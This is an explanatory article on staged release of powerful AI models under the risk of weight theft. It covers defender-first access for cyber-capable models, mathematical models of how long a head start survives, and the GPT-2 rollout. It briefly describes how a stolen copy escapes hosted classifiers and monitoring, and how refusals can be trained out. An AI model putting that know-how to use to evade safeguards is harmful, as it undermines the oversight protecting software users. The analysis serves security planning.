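# Staged release of AI models when the weights can be stolen

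## What staged release is meant to buy, and what a stolen copy changes

Staged release means releasing an AI model in steps, to more people or in more capable versions each time. Between steps, the developer and outside groups study the model, repair what it could damage and work out rules for its use. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for its text generator GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic staged the release of models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The practice relies on nobody getting the model ahead of schedule, and that is no longer true once a thief copies the model's weights.

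### Weights, and who runs them

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers, and the model uses them to turn a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever holds it can run and alter the model without the developer.

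Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud partner. Users type into a chatbot, or connect their own software through an interface called an API, and receive only the answers. The developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests, close an account or change the model for everybody at once. The developer can do none of this with a model that users have downloaded to their own machines. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds that downloading makes it easier to disable safety controls such as content filters. Thinking Machines publishes models with open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download, and does not count on those models still refusing harmful requests after they are downloaded (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*). Before releasing its Inkling models, it retrained versions of them to comply with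 harmful requests, to see what a determined user could get.

Websites that host a model's weights can delete them, as Bengio and colleagues note, which puts off casual users, but nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded. Ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models, so anyone with a copy of one also needs serious computing power to use it.

A stolen copy is a copy of the weights held by someone the developer did not give it to, whether that person broke in or got it from an insider. The holder is in much the same position as someone who downloaded open weights, except that the stolen model is probably more capable than any open-weight model, and its developer never prepared it for use outside the company's servers.

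### How the term changed its meaning

In 2019, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In OpenAI's account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reasoned that larger versions of a model tend to perform better, so a developer can publish a small one first and use what people learn from it to decide about the next. Anyone could download the weights released at each public stage, including those of the full model at the end.

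Most people no longer use "staged release" as they did in the GPT-2 era. In his post *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman complains that the term has grown vague since then, because the leading companies now mostly offer hosted access. For hosted models, he wrote, it means little more than releasing narrowly at first and using the narrow release to notice and fix problems. A company might offer a weaker version before the full one, admit only a few users, or temporarily switch off functions such as fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data). A commenter on the post said the term still implies that the developer does not publish the weights straight away. Official descriptions are broad enough to cover both meanings. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes giving different people different access at different times, such as giving weights to vetted researchers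 but not to the public.

Stein-Perlman doubted that staging mattered much, because new models were then small steps beyond old ones and a company that tested thoroughly and monitored use well would gain little from a slow rollout. He expected staging to matter more once a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse. By the developers' own assessment, cybersecurity has reached that point. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's model Astra no longer needs step-by-step human direction for this work. Given suitable tools and access, it can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them.

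The usual form in 2026 is therefore a capability-gated rollout, in which dangerous abilities go first, or only, to vetted users. OpenAI bases its version, Trusted Access for Cyber, on identity and trust, and defenders who pass the vetting get fewer refusals. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that in testing, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted defenders, responded to 95%. In June 2026, Anthropic instead launched one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers (separate AI systems) screen each request and pass risky ones to a weaker model. A small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

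A gate of this kind sits largely outside the weights, so a thief who copies the file doesn't get the classifiers. The copy includes any refusals trained into the model, but the thief can train them out. Theft therefore changes more now than it would have in 2019. Someone who stole the largest GPT-2 would have had the same file everyone else was going to get some months later. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 would have a powerful model with no working safeguards, and Anthropic has not announced any stage at which the general public would get such a model.

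### What the time is for

Developers and researchers have given four reasons for pausing between stages, and theft does not damage them equally.

The oldest purpose of staged release is to study misuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the GPT-2 schedule as an attempt to "buy time" to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. Nobody has established how long that takes, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years. If the weights are stolen, the research findings still hold, but the thief may use the model before the researchers finish.

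For models that find software flaws, the main purpose of staged release is now to get those flaws repaired. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme through which selected organisations received the model Claude Mythos Preview, promises defenders "a head start". *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why they need one. An attacker has to discover a flaw, turn it into a working attack and strike. A defender has to discover the same flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it and wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. If both sides receive the same model on the same day, each works faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Of the purposes of staged release, repair therefore depends most on keeping the model away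 from attackers.

Developers also use the time to adjust safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring). Between April and June 2026, Anthropic strengthened the classifiers that it then deployed with Fable 5. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks for similar work, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company would widen access to the model's cyber abilities once it was confident of "the right calibration". These safeguards still restrain everyone who has to use the hosted model, which is nearly everyone in most scenarios, but they don't restrain someone who runs a stolen copy.

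The remaining purpose is to agree on norms. During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI worked with the Partnership on AI, a group of AI companies and other organisations, on rules for publishing risky research, and drafted a template contract for sharing models with outside researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering. Such agreements don't bind someone who steals the weights, but they can still bind other developers and apply to the next model.

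### Three clocks

Whether a head start is long enough depends on three durations. The first is the delay before wider release, which the developer chooses and which can be short. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers "in the coming days", although its strongest cyber abilities stayed with trusted testers. The second is the theft lag, the time from when the weights exist to when an attacker holds a usable copy. The third is the time defenders need to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed, much of which depends on people who have never heard of the model.

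The theft lag starts when training ends, before any outsider has access. Anthropic first used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that outside access began on 7 April. For six weeks, then, the model could be stolen but no selected defender was using it yet. Strictly, the exposure begins earlier, because Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and also makes a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards.

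A little arithmetic shows what the delay does. Let *G* be the gap between the end of training and the first outside stage, *T* the theft lag, and *W* the defender-first window, the period in which selected defenders have the model and the public does not. If theft is the only threat, the surviving lead, meaning the part of the window that passes before an attacker has the model, is

min(*W*, max(0, *T* − *G*)).

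If the gap and the theft lag are both six weeks, defenders have no lead, however long the window is. A theft after the window closes doesn't shorten the lead. For a theft between those two points, the outcome depends on whether the remaining lead is at least as long as the time defenders need.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 December, opens it to selected defenders on 1 January and plans a public release for 1 July, giving the defenders a six-month window. On 28 February, a thief copies the weights. The theft lag is about three months, but the defenders had access for only two of them, so the surviving lead is two months. If they needed four months for their repairs, they are halfway through.

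From March to June the thief can run the model without filters, monitoring or an account that could be closed, using it to look for unpatched flaws and study published patches. The selected defenders can still use the model and ship fixes, but they now have to find and fix flaws before an attacker with the same tool exploits them. Organisations outside the programme are worse off because they face the same attacker and can't use the model until July, although they benefit from every patch the selected defenders publish. Other criminals still have no access unless the thief sells or shares the weights. The developer may not know about the theft. If it finds out, it can warn people and admit more defenders immediately, or it can bring the public release forward, which would help the organisations still waiting but might also help some of the criminals.

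### Leaks and substitutes

An access leak can also shorten a head start, and news coverage easily confuses it with theft. In an access leak, someone uses a model without permission while the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's servers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of unauthorised people had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web). An access leak can do harm while it lasts, but the developer can cut off the access, which it cannot do with a stolen copy. Wider early access makes both leaks and theft more likely. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that every additional partner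 raises the chance of a premature release through hacks or leaks, so a developer that recruits more defenders to speed up repair may also be shortening the time they have.

A substitute is any other model good enough for the same task, and it can end a head start without a theft. Another company may build one independently, publish one with open weights, or produce one by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to acquire part of its ability without access to its weights. Independent development can be quick. One month after Mythos Preview went to its first outside users, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 7 May 2026) reported tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software bugs. Because a substitute reduces the defenders' lead only once attackers can use it, GPT-5.5 did not necessarily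 end that lead. OpenAI kept the version with fewer guardrails for vetted defenders.

Substitutes also limit how much lead time defenders can lose to a theft. If attackers would have had an adequate substitute by April anyway, a theft at the end of February shortens the defenders' lead by about a month, even though four months remained in the schedule.

The open questions are how much of the time gained by staging remains after a theft, and whether stages still help once theft is faster than the release schedule. Direct evidence is scarce because, according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate what a lead is worth under stated assumptions, but Landolt and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker stays a generation behind during the pre-release, which would no longer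 be true after a theft. Cases in which models got out early provide real dates, but mostly for models far less dangerous than those of 2026. Evidence on the theft lag comes from expert judgements of how well companies guard their weights, and evidence on substitutes comes from measurements of how fast competitors catch up. For defenders, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the Mythos Preview rollout to compare firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The comparison can show what a head start did for the firms that got one, but not how much of that head start they would have kept after a theft. Working that out requires reasoning about what particular attackers could do with a copy, and reading company policies and laws to see whether anyone has planned for a theft.

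## Mathematical models of a head start that theft can cut short

In the earlier example, the theft happened on 28 February. A developer planning a release can't know the date in advance, so it has to estimate how likely a theft is in any month and how much of the window will probably pass before one. Given a theft rate, the basic calculation is short. Two papers from 2026 extend this approach to cover whether defenders will finish their repairs in time, how long a window should last, and when a developer does better not to withhold a model at all.

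### A theft that could come at any time

The simplest assumption is that theft comes at a constant rate, *L*. If *L* is one-sixth per month, a thief who has not yet succeeded has the same small chance of succeeding on each day that follows, and the average theft lag is six months. The chance that nobody has copied the weights by time *t* is e^(−*Lt*). Suppose the defender-first window opens on the day the weights come into existence and lasts for a time *W*. Adding up that chance over every moment of the window gives the expected surviving lead:

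(1 − e^(−*LW*)) / *L*.

The table applies the formula to windows of six and twelve months. It also covers the case where a developer has the weights for two months before the first defender gets access. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

| Average theft lag | Expected lead, 6-month window | Expected lead, 12-month window | Chance of theft during a 2-month gap before the window | Expected lead, 6-month window after that gap |
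|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 5.2 months | 28% | 2.7 months |
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 2.9 months | 49% | 1.3 months |
| 1 month | 1.0 month | 1.0 month | 86% | 0.1 months |

When theft takes six months on average, a planned six-month head start lasts only 3.8 months on average, because thefts that come after the window closes don't make up for the time lost to early ones. Defenders get all six months in the 37% of cases where no theft happens during the window, and about two and a half months on average in the rest.

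Lengthening the window helps much only if theft is slow. If theft takes six months on average, extending the window from six months to a year adds 1.4 months of expected lead. If it takes one month on average, the same extension adds less than two hours, because somebody has almost certainly taken the weights within the first six months.

Even a short gap before the window can substantially reduce the expected lead. With a six-month average lag and a two-month gap, the chance that theft has already happened when the first defender logs in is 0.28, and the expected lead drops from 3.8 months to 2.7. Doubling the window to a year would raise it to 3.7 months, while closing the gap would restore it to 3.8 without making the public wait any longer. The advantage of closing the gap is greater when theft is faster. At a three-month average lag, closing the gap gives an expected lead of 2.6 months,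 and doubling the window gives only 1.5.

### Whether defenders finish first

Defenders need finished repairs, and a lead of two months is worth little to someone whose repairs take four. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore calculates the chance that defenders get protection in place before two other things happen: an attacker obtains an adequate substitute, or the window closes. He gives the defenders a constant rate too, *m*. His *L* covers every route by which an attacker might get an adequate substitute, and theft is one of them. The chance that defenders finish first is

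*m*/(*m* + *L*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *L*)*W*)).

The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it had no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline value for *m* is 2.5 a year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. The next table uses that value, except in the last column, where defenders work twice as fast.

| Attacker's rate *L* (average wait) | Half-year window | One-year window | Window without end | Half-year window, defenders twice as fast |
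|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 71% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.95 a year (about a year) | 60% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| 4 a year (3 months) | 37% | 38% | 38% | 55% |
| 12 a year (1 month) | 17% | 17% | 17% | 29% |

Even with no theft and no substitutes, defenders fail to finish within half a year in 29% of cases because some repairs take longer than that. A longer window would reduce these failures. Once attackers need only three months on average, a longer window barely helps, while faster repair helps a great deal. Commey gives a starker case in which defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would raise that only to one in nine, or 11.1%.

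Commey's formula describes a single representative repair. If defenders have thousands of repairs to make, each with the same average duration, the percentages can also be read as the share they can expect to finish in time. Finishing 17% would be a poor result, but it would still close a large number of holes.

He also assumes that the attacker and the defenders start on the same day. If the attacker starts two months before the window opens, every percentage must be multiplied by the chance that the attacker still has nothing when it opens. The defenders' chance in a half-year window then falls from 37% to 19% at four a year, and from 17% to about 2% at twelve a year.

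### Theft as one route among several

When an attacker has several independent routes to an adequate substitute, the overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Statisticians call this a competing-risks model because whichever event comes first makes the others irrelevant. The routes Commey considers include theft, leaks, distillation, independent development, access through intermediaries and foreign releases.

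Adding the rates also gives the time lost to theft when attackers have other routes. In the same six-month window with no gap, if theft is the only route and takes six months on average, defenders expect to lose 2.2 of their six months. If attackers would also find some other substitute in six months on average, that route alone leaves an expected lead of 3.8 months. Adding theft doubles the total rate and reduces the lead to 2.6 months, so the same theft risk now removes only 1.2 months. Good security for the weights therefore preserves less time in a field where competitors catch up quickly.

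Commey applies the same reasoning to defenders left out of the early group, who can also look for substitutes, such as an open-weight model or a competitor's product. His first result compares how much time each side has the capability while the developer restricts access, counting early years more heavily than later ones. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than these defenders do. In his baseline, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. Attackers then get 73% of the discounted time they would have had with access from the first day, and defenders get 67%. A higher theft rate raises the attackers' figure but does not change the defenders', since a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software will not steal weights.

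Release isn't necessarily the better choice even when attackers can get substitutes faster than defenders. It would also equip people who have no means of getting a substitute, whom Commey calls opportunistic adversaries. He measures how much release adds to what each group would have had anyway. An attacker who finds substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year has a 61% chance of already holding one after a year, so release adds 39% of the model's full usefulness. At a rate of 4 it adds about 2%, and for an opportunist with no other route it adds all of it. Attackers can still gain more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release helps attackers more because the model is worth five times as much to them.

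### When holding back stops paying

If attackers get substitutes fast enough, controlled access may prevent so little harm that it no longer justifies its costs. Commey works out where that point lies. He begins with sophisticated attackers who could never get a substitute. Control then prevents all the harm they would have done with the model, and suppose that this puts it ahead of open release. As substitutes become quicker to get, control prevents less and less of that harm, while legitimate users go without the model as before. Let θ be control's initial lead as a fraction of all the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. The two policies tie when the attackers' rate reaches

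*L*\* = ρθ/(1 − θ),

where ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. If θ is one half, the tie comes at a rate of 0.35 a year, an average wait of almost three years. If θ is 0.9, it comes at 3.15 a year, just under four months. An average theft lag of three months would be past both points.

There is no tie if θ is 1 or more, because control then stays ahead however fast theft becomes. θ can be this high when open release would enable a great deal of opportunistic misuse or cause lasting losses. There is also no tie if the benefits of release are large enough to put it ahead from the start. Commey also shows that the threshold falls when many independent defenders are more productive than a few, provided that release brings more of them into the work.

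He treats separately the case of a state that already holds an adequate substitute, whether it stole the weights, developed a model or downloaded one. What that state can do is then the same under either policy, so it drops out of the comparison. Open release with safeguards is better than control if

Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m* > ρΔ*I*.

Here Δ*b* is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, Δ*h* is the yearly harm that newly equipped defenders prevent, and Δ*m* is the yearly harm from extra misuse by opportunists. Δ*I* is the expected one-time loss from an irreversible release. With Commey's baseline loss of 0.38 units, the net yearly gain on the left has to exceed 0.13 units. A completed theft by one state therefore removes only one term from the calculation. Whether release is then the better choice depends on the opportunists and the defenders, and the theft provides no evidence about either group.

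### Four policies over 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey combined these pieces in a computer model in which a large capability gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. He used it to compare controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. At his baseline, the defender-first window did slightly better than immediate open release with safeguards, and controlled access came third. The best window lasted 1.72 years, but he warns against reading that length as a recommendation because he allowed no window longer than two years.

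By the formula above, lengthening the window from one year to 1.72 years raises the defenders' chance of finishing first only from 70% to 72%. In the model, the longer wait is worthwhile mainly because it postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversible losses of an open release. If one sophisticated attacker stole the weights but kept the copy private, much of that benefit would remain.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once and recorded which policy was best at each of 2,048 points. The second and third columns below show the results for narrower and wider input ranges, where he reports them.

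| Policy | Best at, main ranges | Best at, narrower ranges | Best at, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | 43.6% | largest share | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | – | – |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

Each share is the fraction of points in a space whose bounds Commey chose, not a probability, and changing those bounds quadruples the share of controlled access. He calls his input values illustrative assumptions and estimated none of them from data. Many of the results are also close. The defender-first window came first at 642 points, but it led by less than 0.01 units at 118 of them.

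The patterns within the exercise are more useful than the totals. Controlled access was best at 25.3% of the points in the slowest quarter of attacker rates and 12.9% in the fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a stronger effect. Controlled access was best at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of misuse and 38.2% in the highest. One input, a one-time cost of controlled access that includes the compromise of the provider, bears directly on theft. It is zero in the baseline. As Commey raised it, the share of points where controlled access was best fell from 25.8% to 12.7%.

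The exercise has two gaps for a developer worried about theft within weeks. First, the attackers' rate never exceeds 3.6 a year in the main ranges, an average wait of more than three months, or 6 a year in the wider ranges, an average wait of two months. Both exclude the one-month case in the table above. Second, the defender-first policy ends with the weights open for anyone to download, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have staged their most capable cyber models as hosted services. The ranking of open release against a window therefore does not settle whether a company should move from a small hosted group to a larger one.

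### A race between patches and exploits

Commey represents the chance of finishing a repair as a single number. Landolt and colleagues instead model each step of the contest between defender and attacker. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond to it. The developer moves first by choosing and announcing how many rounds the defender will have access before everyone else. One defender and one attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

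In each round, a player attempts one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on the AI model in use. The steps are the same as in the earlier account of why defenders need a head start, and the attacker can again work backwards from a published patch to an exploit. Once the attacker has an exploit, he can attack in every remaining round. After the defender ships a patch, one-ninth of users install it each week, a rate Landolt and colleagues based on an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw. An attack on a fully unpatched population does one unit of damage per round, and the damage shrinks as the patch spreads.

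Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the probabilities for successive models from benchmark results, answering in five professional roles that included malware analyst and compliance officer. The estimated weekly chance of finding a flaw rose from 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.31 for Claude Mythos Preview, and the chance of building an exploit rose from 0.14 to 0.26. The defender's chances rose less, from 0.24 to 0.31 for writing a patch and from 0.29 to 0.37 for testing it.

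The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance. The following averages are totals of the steps for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's route through the patch.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
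| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker has Mythos Preview, defender has Opus 4.6 | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

When both sides move from the older model to the newer one, each gets faster, but the attacker's advantage grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving the newer model to the defender alone puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues' main finding is that defenders benefit from having a more capable model than attackers have, but gain little when both sides' models improve together. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

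In the case with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was a window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, that window cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, roughly the damage from three and a half rounds of unhindered attack on one flaw. The laboratory loses 0.05 units for each round of delay, 1.2 in total, so its net gain is about 2.3.

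The analysis supports having some pre-release window more strongly than it supports any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues drew the rates at random from the range of the panel's answers, with a single flaw, a pre-release was best in 95% of draws for this step. The median window in those draws was only 12 rounds, half as long as with two flaws. Real defenders face thousands of flaws, but the model includes at most three because the calculation grows too fast. Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay themselves, after trying a range of values. All five panellists are the same language model in different roles, so they probably share some errors that the spread of their answers doesn't reveal.

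### When theft closes the gap early

In all those draws, the attacker keeps using the older model until the laboratory releases the new one. Suppose instead that the laboratory announces a 24-week head start and a thief has a working copy at the end of week 8.

Everything goes to plan for the first eight weeks. From week 9 the attacker works with the newer model, and his weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 0.14 to 0.26. He also keeps his earlier progress, so if he found a flaw with Opus 4.6, he only has to build the exploit. The capability gap that produced the benefit is now zero, so the window between these two players lasted eight weeks.

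A thief has far less to attack if the theft comes late in the window. For a single flaw, the defender takes about ten weeks on average to ship a patch, and users take nine more weeks to install it. A theft in week 8 therefore comes before most of the protection is in place, but by week 20 the average patch has been installed.

The delay cost also needs correcting. Landolt and colleagues multiply the cost per round by the number of rounds for which the laboratory withholds the model from the attacker. Without theft, that equals the number of rounds for which the laboratory cannot sell the model to the public. If the model is stolen in week 8, the attacker goes without it for only 8 weeks, but a laboratory that keeps to its schedule still loses 24 weeks of public sales. Its delay cost is therefore 1.2 units, of which 0.8 falls after the theft and adds nothing to the gap. Releasing the model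 as soon as it was stolen would reduce the cost to 0.4 units.

In the game, immediate release is the best response to a theft because there is only one attacker, and once he has the model there is nobody left to withhold it from. If there were a second attacker without a copy, waiting out the remaining 16 weeks would still protect defenders against him, and the case for early release would be much weaker.

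How a laboratory should plan for theft depends on whether it would notice one. Without theft, it should lengthen the window until the benefit of one more round falls below the 0.05 that the round takes away. Suppose instead that the chance of theft is one in thirteen each week, so that theft happens after three months on average. The chance that no theft has happened by round 24 is then about 15%. A laboratory that would never notice a theft loses the 0.05 for that round in every case but benefits in only 15% of them, so the round has to be nearly seven times as valuable to be worth adding. The best window is therefore shorter than it would be without theft, though finding its exact length would mean solving the game again.

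A laboratory that detects a theft immediately and then releases the model incurs the cost of round 24 only if that round still brings a benefit. The chance of theft therefore reduces the round's expected cost and expected benefit in the same proportion, so the best planned window remains 24 rounds, although its expected value falls. This reasoning is slightly generous to the defender because it treats a window cut short by surprise like one that was always meant to be short. Detection still has value of its own, because a developer that can tell when its weights have been stolen can plan a longer window than one that cannot.

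Landolt and colleagues consider three arrangements: both sides get the new model together, the defender gets it first, or neither gets it. If a thief copies the weights during the developer's internal testing, before the window opens, the attacker has the new model while the defender has only the old one, which is worse for the defender than any of the three. By the averages in the table, the attacker then has an exploit six weeks before the defender ships a patch. Opening the window ends that disadvantage but gives defenders no lead, and they remain exposed to any exploit the attacker already has until they patch the flaw.

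### The older problem of disclosure deadlines

People who report software flaws have long faced a similar choice of timing. Publishing a flaw at once lets attackers use it before a patch exists, but keeping it secret gives the vendor little reason to hurry. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public-interest body that sets a protected period and a vendor that responds to it. The length of the period affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good it is. As Landolt and colleagues summarise the model, the best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and 90 days became the industry norm.

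Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure as the disclosure problem. An attacker may get an adequate substitute for the AI model before the selected defenders have deployed their protection, just as an attacker may independently find a flaw before the vendor has patched it. The effect of a deadline carries over less easily. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor because publication would embarrass it and endanger its customers, but the end of a defender-first window puts similar pressure on defenders only if they believe the developer will keep to the date.

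Disclosure practice also has a rule for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days to issue a patch. If they meet the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. When the team finds that attackers are already using the flaw against real users, it gives the vendor 7 days instead of 90, but still waits 30 days after the patch if the vendor meets that deadline.

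When one attacker knows the flaw, Project Zero speeds up the repair but still keeps the details from everyone else while users install the patch. A developer whose weights had been stolen could similarly bring in more defenders immediately and keep withholding the model from the public. A game with a single attacker leaves out this option.

The parallel has limits. An attacker who rediscovers a flaw ends the defenders' lead on that flaw, whereas a thief who takes the weights shortens their lead on every flaw the model can find. Attacks on real users also leave traces that many people can notice, and those traces trigger the seven-day rule. A copied file may leave traces only on the developer's own systems, so the developer could keep following the slow schedule without knowing it should have switched to the fast one.

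### Why the theft rate is unlikely to be constant

A constant rate keeps the formulas short, but it implies that a thief who has worked for five months is no closer to success than one who started this morning. Stealing weights and putting them to use takes several steps, and a thief who has finished half of them is closer to success. Commey notes that the total time for a sequence of tasks generally doesn't follow the constant-rate pattern, even if the time for each task does.

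To estimate how much of the lead will survive, a developer needs to know how likely a very early theft is, as well as the average time to theft. Suppose theft takes six months on average and a six-month window opens on the day the weights exist. Defenders get an average lead of 3.8 months if theft comes at a constant rate, 4.4 months if it takes two steps in a row, each at a constant rate and averaging three months, and the full six months if it always takes exactly six. If the window instead opens two months after the weights exist, the chance of theft before it opens is 28% in the first case, 14% in the second and zero in the third.

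In other situations the risk may fall over time. A spy or a disloyal employee may already have access on the first day and could steal the weights within a week. If nobody has such access, months may pass without a serious attempt. A single constant rate of theft averages these two cases and doesn't fit either of them.

The rate of theft also depends on what attackers and developers do. In Commey's model, attackers put more effort into stealing more valuable capabilities, so they will try hardest to get the models most worth withholding. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release could immediately raise the rate, and better security could lower it again. Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, so in his model a developer can add recipients without adding any risk.

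He also assumes that attackers and excluded defenders get their substitutes independently, though one event, such as a thief publishing the weights, could supply them all. He suggests giving theft, leaks, independent development and foreign releases separate rates, or using a Weibull distribution, a standard formula in which the rate can rise or fall over time.

### Numbers the models need

Despite these doubts, the calculations identify what a developer would have to know: how long the weights exist before defenders get them, how early a theft might come, how fast defenders finish repairs, how soon attackers would find another substitute, and whether anyone would notice the theft. They also show that extra months of exclusivity are almost no help against a thief who needs one month, but faster repair and an earlier start help however fast the theft is.

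Commey lists six quantities that his model needs but nobody has measured, including the time sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route and the time between getting access and having working protection. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on what a week of delay costs a laboratory.

Researchers can measure some of the quantities on the defenders' side. Mosk notes that most earlier work on disclosure was theoretical and took the chance that someone finds a flaw as given. Project Glasswing changed that chance for a known group of firms, so he could estimate the effect from public records. Those records also show how fast vendors issue fixes. No comparable record exists for the theft lag, so estimates of it rely on expert judgement.

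## Case reports: GPT-2 and later models copied ahead of schedule

Several AI models since 2019 have reached people outside the developer's control earlier than the developer planned. These cases are too few and too varied to estimate a theft rate for the formulas above, but they provide real dates and show how copies get out. OpenAI and outside researchers documented the first case, GPT-2, in unusual detail. Nobody stole GPT-2, but other groups built their own versions from published research, so the case shows how substitutes affect a staged release. Later cases also include leaked weights and leaked access.

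### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few opening lines, the model could produce a page or more of fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the other three, as well as the training data and code.

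There was no schedule at that point. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not describe a gradual release of the whole model family until May. The full sequence of releases took 264 days. In the table below, parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the last column gives the results of a reader survey by Cornell University researchers.

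| Version | Public release | Days since the first release | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 14 February | 0 | – |
| 355 million | early May | about 80 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August | 187 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | 264 | 6.91 |

Some of OpenAI's reasons had little to do with this model. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on interviews with many of the people involved, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who called the decision partly symbolic. Staff expected progress to speed up and wanted the field to practise cautious publication before it mattered a great deal. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model, so OpenAI also felt some urgency to raise the risks before somebody else released such a system in the usual way.

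OpenAI never expected to be the only one with the capability for long. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and it hoped only to limit how many would do so at first. In May, when deciding to release the 355-million-parameter version, it considered how soon others were likely to publish something similar and concluded that many groups could already train a model of that size.

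### What researchers learned between stages

In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with selected outside researchers, under a contract that limited them to an agreed project and barred them from passing the model on. By August it had named four partners. The Cornell group studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on ways to measure bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has retrained the model on specialised material.

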